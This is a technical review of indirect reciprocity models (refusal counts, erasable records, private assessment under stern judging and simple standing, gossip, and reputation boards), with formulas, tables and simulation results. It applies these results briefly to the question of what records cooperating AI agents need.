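What a shared record must contain depends on how two payoff differences compare, and in the donation game they are always equal. Any prisoner's dilemma can be rescaled so that each player gets 1 if both help and 0 if both refuse. On this scale, g is the extra amount an agent gains by refusing a partner that helps, and l is the amount it loses by helping a partner that refuses. In the donation game, helping lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, so g and l both equal c/(b − c), which is 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1.

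In other games, g and l differ. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals that mob a predator together. Joining in is always risky, but much less risky when others join too, so l is larger than g. Economists call this *strategic complementarity*. In the opposite case, *strategic substitutability*, g is larger than l, and refusing is most tempting when the partner helps.

Takahashi (2010) studied a very large population whose members see only first-order information, meaning their partners' past actions. He found that this can support full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if agents are always indifferent between helping and refusing, because they are then willing to treat partners with different histories differently, much as they do under generous scoring. With strategic complementarity, he also found equilibria in which agents strictly prefer to follow the strategy. Clark and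 colleagues point out that this part of his model has no noise or newcomers, and that agents coordinate by a shared calendar.

In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) let each agent see only a random sample of its partner's past actions. They also added a small share of agents whose behaviour is fixed, whether or not it benefits them. Because of these agents, some partners refuse more often than others, so a partner that has refused in the past is more likely to refuse now. Unless g equals l, the temptation to refuse depends on what the partner is about to do, so an agent cannot remain exactly indifferent towards all partners.

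If g is larger than l, cooperation collapses completely in the model. Refusing then benefits an agent most when its partner is likely to help, so agents that help at all do so mainly when they expect a refusal. An agent that always refuses therefore receives at least as much help as anyone else without ever giving any.

If l is larger than g and agents see a sample of at least two of a partner's past actions, full cooperation is possible. All ordinary agents help partners with no refusals in the sample and refuse those with two or more. When the sample contains exactly one refusal, some help and some refuse. Some have to refuse, because otherwise agents could refuse occasionally at almost no risk. But if all of them did, refusals would spread. With samples of two, each refusal appears in two later samples on average, so it would cause two more.

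Heller and Mohlin work through an example with g = 1, l = 3 and samples of two actions, in which the few unusual agents help or refuse at random. A partner with one refusal in its sample is one of these unusual agents with probability 1/3, so it refuses now with probability 1/6. Refusing such a partner therefore brings an immediate expected gain of 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3. But the refusal appears in two later samples on average, and each time a share q of agents responds by refusing, which lowers the refuser's payoff by 4. The expected loss is 8q, which equals the gain when q = 1/6.

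In the donation game, where g equals l, cooperation remains an equilibrium in the model but is not evolutionarily stable. This matches the result for generous scoring, in which agents have no incentive either to comply or to deviate.

### Counting refusals

Clark and colleagues replace the sample with a complete count of each agent's refusals. Their model has an infinite population in which some agents leave each round and newcomers replace them. Agents follow a strategy called GrimK:

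1. A newcomer starts with a count of zero.
2. Each refusal adds one to the count, whatever the reason for it. Because of noise, an act of help occasionally adds one too.
3. An agent's record is good as long as its count is below a threshold K.
4. When two agents meet, they help each other if both records are good. Otherwise both refuse.

An agent that refuses a partner with a bad record still adds to its own count of refusals, just as under image scoring. Here, though, the partner will also refuse, so the agent would lose l by helping. If l is large enough, the agent prefers to refuse, even though the refusal goes on its record.

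K must be high enough that noise and justified refusals don't give nearly everyone a bad record, but low enough that newcomers can't cheat many times without consequences. Suppose agents stay for five rounds on average and 2% of helpful acts count as refusals. If everyone follows the strategy with K = 1, about 25% of agents have good records in the long run. With K = 2, the share can settle at about 99% if the population starts with good records, but it settles at about 65% if everyone starts with a bad record.

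When agents stay for a long time and noise is rare, the strategy supports cooperation if

g < l/(1 + l).

Two requirements produce this condition. Let p be the share of agents with good records.

A newcomer gains g by cheating a partner with a good record, so to deter cheating, each mark must reduce the agent's later payoffs by more than g. But newcomers cannot avoid all marks, because a share 1 − p of their partners have bad records, and they earn a mark when they refuse those partners, as they must. If a mark reduced later payoffs by more than p, newcomers' expected lifetime payoff would be below the population average, which is impossible because everyone starts as a newcomer. So g must be smaller than p.

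The other requirement concerns an agent that is one mark away from a bad record and meets a partner whose record is already bad. The strategy requires the agent to refuse to help, but helping would keep its own record good until it meets the next partner with a bad record. Helping lowers its payoff by l now and earns it p/(1 − p) on average before that next meeting. The agent therefore refuses only if l is larger than p/(1 − p), which means that p must be below l/(1 + l).

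So p, the share of agents with good records, must lie between g and l/(1 + l). If g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, at most about 71% of agents can have good records, and two randomly paired agents both have good records at most about half the time. The condition always fails in the donation game, where g = l. For example, if both are 1/2, p would have to be above 1/2 and below 1/3. Clark and colleagues also show that when l is no larger than g, no strategy based only on counts of an agent's own actions gives agents a strict incentive to cooperate.

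### Adding what the partner did

A record can include more than an agent's own actions without tracking standing. Heller and Mohlin considered a record that also shows what the agent's partner did in each sampled encounter. With at least two encounters in the sample, cooperation is possible if g is below (1 + l)/2, which in the donation game means b > 2c.

The same condition applies if the record shows only whether an encounter ended in conflict, meaning that at least one side refused. This record doesn't show which side refused, so a one-sided refusal adds a conflict to both agents' records. If g is above (1 + l)/2, deterring a refusal requires more than half a refusal in response on average. Because both agents draw that response, each refusal causes more than one further refusal, and cooperation breaks down. If g is below that level, a registry that lists only failed transactions can still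 support cooperation in a large population, because an agent that always refuses has a conflict in every encounter.

Heller and Mohlin found that a record supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma if it shows how an agent treated partners that helped and hides how it treated partners that refused. An agent can then refuse a partner that refuses without harming its own record. This avoids the indefinite chain of judgments because what the record shows depends on what the partner did in that encounter, not on the partner's reputation. But the method requires both parties to act, so it does not apply when a donor decides whether to help a passive recipient.

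In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), the shared record is a single mark. Each agent has two encounters, one when young and one when old. An agent that refuses to help a partner who helped gets a mark that only its next partner sees. Honest agents always help unmarked partners and refuse to help marked ones, while the rest are self-interested. If at least half of agents are honest, there is an equilibrium in which all young self-interested agents also help unmarked partners. But when 60% of agents are honest and the payoff from refusing to help a helpful partner is three times that from mutual help, there is also an equilibrium in which no young self-interested agents help. In that case, they start to help only if they expect at least about 24% of other young self-interested agents to help.

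The table compares the records. The conditions for sampled records assume samples of at least two encounters.

| What the record shows | Condition for stable cooperation | Donation game with b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of the agent's own actions (Heller and Mohlin) | g < l | Only neutrally stable |
| A count of its refusals (Clark and colleagues) | g < l/(1 + l) | Fails |
| Whether past encounters ended in conflict (Heller and Mohlin) | g < (1 + l)/2 | Holds |
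| Both parties' actions (Heller and Mohlin) | g < (1 + l)/2 | Holds |
| Its actions towards partners that helped (Heller and Mohlin) | Any prisoner's dilemma | Holds |
| Current standing under a leading-eight rule (Glynatsi and colleagues) | b > c in the donation game, with rare errors | Holds |

The two literatures study different games, which is why the economists' finding that first-order records can be enough seems to contradict the evolutionary results. Agents need a reason to treat refusers differently from helpers. Evolutionary theorists mostly use the donation game, in which an agent gives up the same payoff by helping whether its partner helps or refuses, so the reason has to come from the record. In the games where counts of refusals are enough, the reason comes from the payoffs, because an agent loses more by helping a partner that refuses.

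The record AI agents need therefore depends on what they do together. If two agents work on a joint task that fails unless both contribute, an agent that contributes alone wastes its effort, and a count of each agent's past refusals may be enough. If one agent gives up a fixed amount to answer another's request, as in the donation game, the record must also contain some information about the agents it refused.

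### Records that agents can edit

So far, every action has entered the record. On many review sites, however, a seller can persuade or pay an unhappy customer to remove a review. Pei cites Nosko and Tadelis, who found that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey showed that far more customers were dissatisfied.

In Pei's model, each action produces a signal, which the agent can keep in its record or erase. The agent cannot invent signals. Partners see the signals that remain, but not how many encounters the agent has had or when they took place. Similarly, the review site Yelp shows how many ratings a restaurant has received but not how many people have eaten there.

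Agents may still have a reason to help, because only real help produces a good signal. But Pei proves that in every equilibrium, agents that stay active for long enough almost never help. An agent can always refuse, erase the signal and continue with the same record, so its prospects never get worse. It therefore helps only if helping improves them. Prospects can improve only up to some maximum, so there is a limit to how often help can be rewarded, and an agent that has reached the maximum has nothing more to gain from helping.

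The proof gives a number for this limit. Suppose an agent survives each round with probability s, so that it expects 1/(1 − s) rounds. Suppose it also values a payoff one round away at r times the same payoff today, apart from the risk of not surviving. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the highest and lowest payoffs in a round differ by 4. The share of encounters in which agents help is then at most

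4rs(1 − s)/(1 − rs).

With r = 0.99, an agent will help at most about 400 times, however long it lives. If agents expect 1,000 rounds, they help in at most 36% of encounters. The limit falls to about 4% for 10,000 rounds and about 0.04% for a million. For 100 rounds, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

In standard models, agents that expect to live longer value the future more, which makes cooperation easier. This holds here too, but longer lives also fill the population with old agents that have excellent records and no reason to help. The formula loses its force if r = 1, when agents discount the future only because they might leave.

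Agents with very short lives do not cooperate either, because they have too little future to gain from a good record. Some cooperation is possible when lives are of intermediate length, but only with strategic substitutability, meaning that g is larger than l. In Pei's example, "juniors" have never helped anyone and "seniors" have helped at least once. Seniors refuse everyone. Juniors always help seniors and sometimes help each other, because that is how they become seniors. They are willing to help seniors, who are certain to refuse, because when g is larger than l an agent gives up less by helping someone who refuses than by helping someone who helps. If lives are too long, most agents are seniors, so few juniors remain to help them and becoming a senior is no longer worthwhile.

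Pei shows that if agents can erase signals from their first-order records and g is no larger than l, which includes the donation game, no cooperation survives, however long agents live. The result covers equilibria that are robust to small private differences in the agents' payoffs. It reverses the earlier finding that first-order records work best under strategic complementarity.

The long-life result depends on a record looking the same after an erased encounter as it did before. If a registry logged every encounter automatically, partners could notice that an outcome was missing, and Pei's theorem would no longer apply.

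Erasure also weakens incentives when agents do not control it. Li and Lukyanov let each mark disappear with some probability before the next partner sees it. For any given expectation about how others will behave, this makes cheating more attractive. If every mark disappears, all self-interested agents refuse to help, and only honest agents still do.

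## Why cooperation fails when observers judge separately

The leading eight depend on observers sharing the same label for each agent to remain stable. Under private assessment, two honest agents that apply the same rule can disagree after a single missed or misread encounter. The disagreement then spreads because each observer judges a donor partly by its own opinion of the recipient.

### One mistaken opinion

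Suppose three agents, A, B and C, all use stern judging and think well of one another. The first two steps below follow an example from *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023).

1. B helps A. C makes a mistake and marks B as bad.
2. B asks C for help. C refuses, as it should refuse an agent it considers bad. A and B think that B is good, so the refusal looks unjustified to them and they mark C as bad.
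3. C asks A for help. A refuses, and B approves. C still thinks well of itself, so it marks A as bad.

After a single mistake, A and B think well of each other and badly of C, while C thinks badly of both. Under stern judging this split is permanent. When A helps B, C thinks worse of A for helping an agent C considers bad. When C refuses to help A, A and B count it against C because they consider A good.

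Under simple standing, the same three agents recover. The next time A helps B, C marks A as good again, because helping counts as good under this rule even when the recipient is bad. C will then help A when asked, which restores C's own standing.

### The punishment dilemma

The leading eight depend on agents being able to refuse bad recipients without losing their good standing. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, explain why disagreement undermines this. When a donor refuses a recipient it considers bad, observers who consider that recipient good disapprove of the donor. The donor's reputation suffers even though it did what the rule required, judged by its own opinions.

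How much it suffers depends on how many others like the recipient. Let p be the share of observers who think the recipient is good. With a public record, p is always 0 or 1. Under private assessment it can lie anywhere in between. If nobody makes a further error, the share of observers who approve of the donor is as follows:

| Rule | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 |
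| Simple standing | 1 | 1 − p |
| Stern judging | p | 1 − p |

A good reputation is worth b under these rules, so the donor gains from helping if the first column exceeds the second by more than c/b, which is 1/3 in the running example. This happens when p is above 1/3 under simple standing and above 2/3 under stern judging. If half the population likes the recipient, the donor therefore does better to help under simple standing, even if it dislikes the recipient, and to refuse under stern judging, even if it likes the recipient.

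The table also shows a trade-off between agreement and incentives. Observers who use image scoring ignore the recipient's reputation, so they can disagree about a donor only if one of them makes a mistake. But image scoring gives agents no reason to refuse to help bad agents. Stern judging gives them the strongest reason, but it turns every disagreement about a recipient into a disagreement about the donor. Under simple standing, observers consider the recipient's reputation only when the donor refuses to help.

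### Stern judging ends at one half

A short calculation shows how far the damage goes under stern judging. Suppose that everyone uses the rule in a very large population, that donors help exactly those they consider good, and that a share g of all opinions is good. An observer approves of a donor in two cases. Either both think well of the recipient and the donor helps, or both think badly of it and the donor refuses. If their opinions are independent, the probability of one or the other is g² + (1 − g)². For the share of good opinions to stay constant, it must satisfy

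g = g² + (1 − g)².

The solutions are g = 1 and g = 1/2. The margin by which good opinions outnumber bad ones is m = 2g − 1, and each time agents replace all their opinions, the new margin is m². A margin of 1 stays at 1, but any smaller margin shrinks towards zero, so only g = 1/2 is stable. If observers also assign the wrong label with probability μ, the new margin is (1 − 2μ)m², and g = 1 is no longer a solution. If all opinions start out good and the error rate is 1%, the share of good opinions in successive rounds is 99%, 97%, 93%, 87%, 77%, 64%, 54% and 50%.

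At g = 1/2, a good label carries no information. Half of the observers consider the recipient bad, and they approve of an agent that refuses to help. An agent that always refuses therefore receives help half the time and never gives it, earning 1.5 per round. An agent that follows stern judging also receives help half the time, but it gives help equally often and earns 1. An agent that always helps earns 0.5. Always refusing earns the most for any values of b and c.

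The most important assumption here is that opinions are independent. It fits a population in which so few agents see each encounter that two observers rarely base their opinions on the same events. Krellner and Han point out that independence gives the lowest possible agreement for a given share of good opinions. If opinions are independent and 60% of them are good, two observers agree about a third agent 52% of the time. They would always agree if everyone liked the same 60% of agents and disliked the other 40%.

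More agreement among observers slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Suppose all agents watch every encounter and their judgments differ only because each agent independently makes errors 1% of the time. Two observers who agree about a recipient then also agree about the donor, apart from new errors, so disagreement builds up only as fast as errors occur. The share of good opinions still falls, but it takes about a hundred rounds instead of eight to come within one percentage point of one half.

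Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, solved the general case. In their model, a fraction q of the population observes each encounter, observers sometimes assign the wrong label, and donors sometimes fail to give the help they intended. They tracked the probability that two random observers both think well of a third agent, rather than assuming the observers' opinions are independent. The terms involving three observers' opinions cancel, and the remaining equations have one meaningful solution, g = 1/2. When very few agents observe each encounter and donors always give the help they intend, their equation reduces to the simple one above.

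Uchida and Sasaki found one exception, a population in which everyone sees every encounter and nobody misjudges it. The share of good opinions is then 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the probability that intended help fails, so it stays at about 99% when ε is 1%. But in a simulation of 100 agents with q = 0.99 and 1% errors in judgment, opinions were in complete disorder after 5,000 encounters, or about 50 turns as donor for each agent. Uchida and Sasaki attribute the collapse to the fact that stern judging has no way to repair a mismatch between two observers.

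### Missing information and disagreement

When agents judge separately and miss some encounters, cooperation could fail because they lack information or because they disagree. A comparison with public records helps to separate these causes. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) studies a public record that captures each action with probability q and otherwise leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. Missed actions do not change the conditions for stable cooperation, because each action is q times as likely to affect the donor's reputation but each reputation lasts 1/q times as long, and the two effects cancel exactly. A public record can therefore miss 10% of encounters without harm, but if observers each miss a different 10% and agents occasionally fail to help, cooperation under stern judging falls to one half.

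Kim and Murase also analysed reputations that fade. In each meeting, the donor and all observers either identify the recipient's reputation, with probability q, or all treat it as unknown. Stable cooperation then requires b · q > c, so more than a third of reputations must be available when b = 3 and c = 1. Costly punishment widens the range of conditions that support cooperation, as it does when reputations are always visible. Cooperation can therefore survive fading if q is high enough, but under stern judging with private assessment, any error rate above zero undermines it to the same extent.

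### The leading eight in simulation

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested all eight rules in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their simulations, the donor and recipient always learn the outcome of an encounter, and every other agent learns it with probability 0.9. Each agent that learns the outcome has a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse, and then updates its own opinion of the donor.

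Hilbe and colleagues first kept strategies fixed in a population of 90 agents: 30 used one of the leading eight strategies, 30 always helped and 30 always refused. After two million encounters, agents using stern judging labeled everyone good or bad at random, and agents using L8 considered everyone bad. Agents using L3 or L4 considered 31% of the constant refusers good, and agents using L5 considered 42% of them good.

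Strategies then spread by imitation among 50 agents, with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents tended to copy others with higher payoffs and very rarely tried one of the three strategies at random. The table shows how often the population used each strategy in the long run.

| Rule | The rule itself | Always refuse | Always help |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 30.0% | 65.8% | 4.3% |
| L2, consistent standing | 89.1% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
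| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| L6, stern judging | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | 24.4% | 70.1% | 5.5% |
| L8, judging | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% for L8 is misleading because its users consider everyone bad and never help. L3 to L6 fail because they give a bad donor a good reputation for refusing to help another bad agent, so agents that always refuse earn good reputations from one another. Once refusers have taken over, a single agent using one of these rules has less than one chance in a thousand of spreading its rule through the population.

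L1 and L7 can return after a collapse because they do not reward refusers in this way. But they approve of helping bad agents, which lets agents that always help spread. Refusers then exploit these agents, and the cycle starts again. The refusal phase lasts longest, so L1 and L7 prevail less than a third of the time.

Only L2 did well against both alternatives. It disapproves when a good agent helps a bad one, which limits the spread of agents that always help. Unlike stern judging, it lets a bad agent restore its reputation by helping anyone. Even so, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. When every agent used L2 and observed every encounter, cooperation still fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. L2 always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors accumulate. Further simulations suggested that rules differing from L2 in a single entry could displace it.

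### Which rules can remain stable

These simulations suggest that nearly all of the leading eight fail under private assessment. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analytical work qualifies that conclusion, especially for simple standing.

Private assessment is hard to analyse because it involves so many opinions, 100 million for 10,000 agents. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) replaced these opinions with one number for each agent, its "goodness", the share of the population that considers it good. They assumed that everyone observes every encounter and independently assigns the wrong label with probability e. A recipient with goodness p then gets help with probability p, and the donor's new goodness depends only on p and on whether the donor helped.

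Under simple standing with e = 1%, a donor that helps ends up with a goodness of 99%, whatever the recipient's goodness was. A donor that refuses ends up with 0.99 − 0.98p. Applying these two formulas repeatedly produces the whole distribution:

- About 98% of agents helped in their last turn as donor and have a goodness of 99%.
- About 1% refused one of these well-liked agents after misjudging it. Their goodness is about 2%.
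- Nearly all the rest refused one of those disliked agents. Since most observers shared the donor's view, their goodness is about 97%.

In a finite population, each group spreads into a narrow bell curve around its value. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that the sum of these curves closely matched simulations with 500 agents. Stern judging instead produces a single peak at one half.

Their 2023 study used this method to test all 16 rules based on second-order information, checking each against the other 15. Only three can be evolutionarily stable, and stern judging is not one of them. Under the first, observers judge everyone bad, so nobody helps intentionally. Under the second, *shunning*, observers disapprove of anyone who deals with a bad recipient. This rule is stable only within a narrow range and produces hardly any cooperation. The third is simple standing, under which agents help in a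 fraction of about 1 − 2e of encounters. With an error rate of 10%, simple standing was stable at b = 3c. Image scoring displaced it when b was at most 1.1 times c, and a rule under which observers approve of everyone displaced it when b was at least 20 times c. Its stable range widens as errors become rarer.

In a second study from the same year, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki extended the method to all leading-eight rules but tested them only against players who always help and players who always refuse. The rules fall into three types, depending on how observers judge help given to a bad recipient.

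| Rules | Help to a bad recipient counts as | Cooperation when errors are rare | Resistance to the two alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | Good, if the donor was good | Almost full | Constant helpers spread if b > 2c |
| L2, L5 | Bad, unless the donor was bad | About 80% | Holds over a wider range of b/c |
| L6, L8 | Bad | At most 50% | Constant refusers always displace L6, and L8 unless b/c is above roughly 5 to 10 |

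On this test, simple standing is not stable at b = 3 and c = 1, although the earlier study found that it could be. By the formulas above, with e = 1%, an agent that uses simple standing earns about 1.96 per round, a constant refuser about 0.09, and a constant helper 1.97. The constant helper, which has a goodness of 99%, earns slightly more than simple standing because it never loses its reputation by refusing someone others like. Its advantage over simple standing is about e(b − 2c), which is positive whenever b exceeds 2c.

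The earlier study did not include an agent that never refuses. The closest alternative tries to approve of everyone but mistakenly considers 1% of recipients bad and refuses them, and it earns only 1.95. The stability of simple standing in the running example therefore depends on a difference of about 0.01 per round. Constant refusers do far worse in both studies while they are rare, so the main danger is that helpers spread first, which would then allow constant refusers to spread.

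Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the contrast with Hilbe and colleagues' results to the different questions the two models address. Their own model tests whether a rare alternative earns more than the prevailing rule in a very large population. Hilbe and colleagues' simulations follow 50 agents through a long series of chance takeovers, so a rule also has to recover after refusers have won, which simple standing almost never does. Those simulations also used b = 5c, well above the point at which constant helpers gain an advantage.

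The two groups also modelled errors differently. Observers in the simulations misread the action, while those in the analytical work mislabel it. This difference probably matters less, since *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) notes that the two kinds of error have similar effects when nearly everyone is in good standing.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's results also require every agent to watch every encounter, which Krellner and Han consider impossible in practice. The simpler models that assume independent opinions describe the opposite case, in which almost nobody watches. To cover the range between them, Krellner and Han simulated 171 strategies in populations of 100 agents and developed a model that predicts the share of good opinions and the level of agreement at any observation rate. They found that some rules produce high agreement even though all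 agents judge separately. Rules that approve of help regardless of who receives it can do this because everyone who correctly sees an agent help forms the same opinion of it.

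## How separate opinions are brought into agreement

Reputations can work even if observers don't agree about everyone. Some populations fall between fully separate opinions and a single public record because their members watch some of the same encounters, tell each other what they think, or consult a common source. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, describe all of these cases with two numbers: the share of opinions that are good, and the probability that a second observer considers an agent good, given that the first one does. The two numbers are equal if opinions are independent, and the second is 1 if there is a public record.

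Murase and Hilbe prove that when opinions are independent, no cooperative rule based on second-order information is evolutionarily stable. Suppose Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob, which she cannot infer from hers. She therefore has no reason to base her decision on her own opinion of Bob. If helping improves her reputation enough on average to outweigh what she gives up, she should help everyone, and otherwise she should help no one. The proof does not rule out a stable mixture of strategies. In earlier models, for example, simple standing can coexist with constant helpers.

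### How much agreement is enough

The stern-judging calculation can be extended to partial agreement. Suppose that with probability r the donor and the observer hold the same, synchronised opinion of the recipient, and that otherwise their opinions are independent. The observer approves whenever the two agree, so the share g of good opinions stays constant if

g = r + (1 − r)[g² + (1 − g)²].

The solutions are g = 1 and g = 1/[2(1 − r)]. The second is 1/2 when r = 0, rises to 2/3 at r = 1/4 and reaches 1 at r = 1/2. Full good standing is stable only if r is above 1/2, because a rare bad opinion can lead to new ones in two ways, when the donor holds it and when the observer does. In each case the other party disagrees with probability 1 − r, so every bad opinion leads to about 2(1 − r) new ones. Bad opinions die out only if that number is below one.

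This simplified illustration assumes that errors are extremely rare. If observers also assign the wrong label 1% of the time, there is no sharp threshold, and the share of good opinions is 70% at r = 0.3, 91% at r = 0.5 and 98% at r = 0.8. Initial reputations make no difference in the long run, at least when assessment is fully public or fully private. In *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) proved for five common rules that reputations settle at a single level in both cases, provided the mix of strategies doesn't change.

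Agents may benefit from following stern judging well before everyone is in good standing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a donor gains from helping a recipient it likes if the probability that an observer shares its opinion exceeds 2/3. At the lower solution this probability is r + 1/2, so r must exceed 1/6, or c/(2b) in general. Just above this threshold, agents help in about 60% of encounters.

Simple standing has the opposite problem. When errors are rare, nearly everyone is in good standing at any r, but a donor gains by helping a recipient it considers bad if more than a third of observers are likely to approve of that recipient. Observers with independent opinions almost certainly approve, so simple standing can be sustained only if r exceeds 2/3, or 1 − c/b in general. A larger benefit therefore makes stern judging easier to sustain and simple standing harder.

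| Probability r of a shared opinion | Good opinions, stern judging | Does following it pay? | Good opinions, simple standing | Does following it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No | Nearly 100% | No |
| 0.25 | 67% | Yes | Nearly 100% | No |
| 0.6 | Nearly 100% | Yes | Nearly 100% | No |
| 0.75 | Nearly 100% | Yes | Nearly 100% | Yes |

Observers can disagree even when they watch the same encounters. Under stern judging, occasional errors throw opinions into disorder even if everyone watches every encounter. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations of simple standing with 2% errors, if one observer considered an agent good, another did too about 98% of the time. Agents that always help still gain an advantage once b exceeds about 2c, because when one observer considers an agent bad, about half of the others still consider it good.

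Stability in Murase and Hilbe's model requires enough agreement. They tested these rules only against agents that act differently, not ones that judge differently, so enough agreement may not be sufficient for stability.

### Gossip

Theorists have often justified assuming a public record by saying that gossip spreads quickly. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip that assumption requires. In their model, each agent first judges every other agent from one randomly chosen encounter. The agents then gossip in one of two ways. Either they repeatedly ask random peers about a third agent and adopt the answers, or each agent consults a single shared source with some probability. The paper shows that the two forms of gossip are mathematically equivalent once their parameters are converted.

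Their formula for stern judging, as Murase and Hilbe restate it, gives a threshold of r ≈ 0.18 for b = 3, c = 1 and 2% errors, close to the 1/6 of the simplified calculation. But the number of messages agents need to reach this threshold differs greatly between the two forms of gossip. With random peers, the number of rounds grows with the population, because two agents agree only if their opinions can be traced back to the same agent. In a population of 10,000, each agent has to ask about every other agent roughly 2,000 times between one set of observations and the next. With a single source, two agents share its opinion whenever both consult it, so each needs to consult it with a probability of only about 42%. To bring r above 1/2, each agent would need to ask random peers about every other agent roughly 7,000 times, or consult the single source with a probability of 71%.

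Gossip of this kind makes opinions more alike but not more accurate. Suppose each observer wrongly considers 1% of good agents bad. Without gossip, each good agent is refused by about 1% of its partners. After enough gossip, everyone refuses the same 1% or so of good agents, and no one refuses the rest. The average number of mistaken refusals is unchanged, but a few agents now receive all of them until observers next judge their conduct. However, the mistakes no longer cause further disagreements.

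Kawakatsu and colleagues also considered biased gossip, in which agents pass on false information about someone's standing. Such gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on whether the bias is positive or negative and how strong it is. They did not model agents that choose their lies strategically. Evidence on gossip among language-model agents comes from separate experiments.

### An institution that broadcasts judgments

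A board of observers can replace gossip by announcing one reputation for each agent. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin studied boards of different sizes and strictness in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021). Each member judges an agent from a separate encounter. A strict board declares the agent good only if every member approves, while a tolerant board needs only one member's approval.

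In simulations with 50 agents, b = 5 and c = 1, for each of four assessment rules at least one board produced far more cooperation than private assessment. The best board always had more than one member, but two were typically enough. Strict boards worked best under stern judging and simple standing, because they kept agents in bad standing for refusing to help good recipients. Tolerant boards worked best under image scoring and shunning, where one encounter with a bad agent can start a chain of refusals. If one member sees an agent refuse a bad recipient and the other sees it help someone, a tolerant board leaves the agent's reputation intact.

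A board's strictness also determines which mistakes it makes. If each of two members independently errs 1% of the time, a strict board wrongly condemns about 2% of good agents and clears only 0.01% of bad ones, while a tolerant board wrongly condemns only 0.01% of good agents and clears about 2% of bad ones. Unlike an agent that copies a random peer, a board of three that decides by majority errs less often than any one of its members, about 0.03% of the time.

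Agents also have to prefer the board's announcements to their own judgment. Radzvilavicius and colleagues introduced a single follower of the board into a population of private judges and let successful behaviour spread by imitation. Under stern judging, following a strict board often took over, at first because it saved agents the cost of helping. When opinions are in disorder, a strict board considers most agents bad, so its first follower refuses most requests, yet half of the private judges still approve of it. Cooperation improves only once more agents follow the board.

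When nearly everyone follows the board, an agent that relies on its own judgment does worse, because it refuses agents whom everyone else considers good. The incentive to follow the board remains even when the board is wrong. Suppose a board using stern judging wrongly condemns B, and A knows this. A still does better to refuse B, because helping would give A a bad reputation too. A's knowledge, which could correct the mistake, goes unused, and B has to wait until it can earn a new reputation.

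Judging and broadcasting take effort. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, a 2024 paper, proposes funding this work from a common pool. Radzvilavicius and colleagues estimate that each agent would pay up to b − cρ per round, where b is the benefit of cooperation, c is its cost, and ρ is the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for the institution to replace universal refusal. If b = 3, c = 1 and ρ = 2, an agent would pay at most 1 per round. With 10,000 agents and ten board members, each member could then earn up to 1,000 per round.

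That income gives members something to lose if they take bribes. Radzvilavicius and colleagues conclude that a member resists a bribe B if (1 − p)B is less than its income, where p is the chance of discovery. This looks too optimistic, because a member that isn't caught keeps both the bribe and the income. If being caught means losing both, a member resists only when (1 − p)B is less than p times its income. With a 10% chance of discovery, this lowers the largest bribe it would resist from about 1,111 to about 111. Their calculation covers a single round, and a member that expects to serve for longer would have more to lose.

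### Judging from the donor's point of view

Observers can avoid some disagreements without sharing their opinions of the recipient. Radzvilavicius and colleagues also model empathy, where an observer judges a donor by the *donor's* opinion of the recipient. Under stern judging, a donor that refuses someone it considers bad then earns approval even from observers who consider the recipient good. If observers take the donor's view with probability E, the equation for g is the same as before, with E in place of r.

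In the simulations, under stern judging, private judges with empathy cooperated as much as a population that followed a strict institutional board. Under simple standing, the population with the board cooperated more. Populations with a lot of empathy were usually less likely to adopt a board, since they had less to gain from it.

The drawback is that observers must find out what the donor believed. Radzvilavicius and colleagues point out that this takes mental effort, that observers can get it wrong, and that donors can lie. A donor could claim to think badly of everyone it meets. If observers always believed this, the donor would keep a good reputation while refusing every request, and earn 3 per round instead of 2. Requiring donors to record their opinion of a recipient before the request arrives would only stop them from inventing a reason afterwards.

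### Forgiving more, or looking twice

Schmid and co-authors proposed generous assessment in 2021 and graded scores in 2023 to make judgments less sensitive to disagreement. A generous observer sometimes approves of an action that is bad under the rule. With graded scores, an opinion can take several values, so one bad impression lowers a reputation without ruining it. Kawakatsu and colleagues list both among the mechanisms that could help maintain cooperation under private assessment.

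Generosity raises the share of good opinions, but it does not solve the incentive problem. If observers using stern judging forgive each apparent offence with probability r, g follows the same equation as with shared opinions. But Alice still can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, so she has no reason to act on hers. Observers also forgive agents that refuse without cause. Murase and Hilbe extend their result to graded scores. If opinions are independent, a population that uses such scores cannot keep out agents that help at random as often as its members do, because observers can't tell these agents from members.

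Another remedy is to gather more evidence before judging. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, Michel-Mata and co-authors found in a 2024 *Nature* paper that observers can sustain cooperation by looking at several actions and forgiving some bad ones, a method they call "look twice, forgive once".

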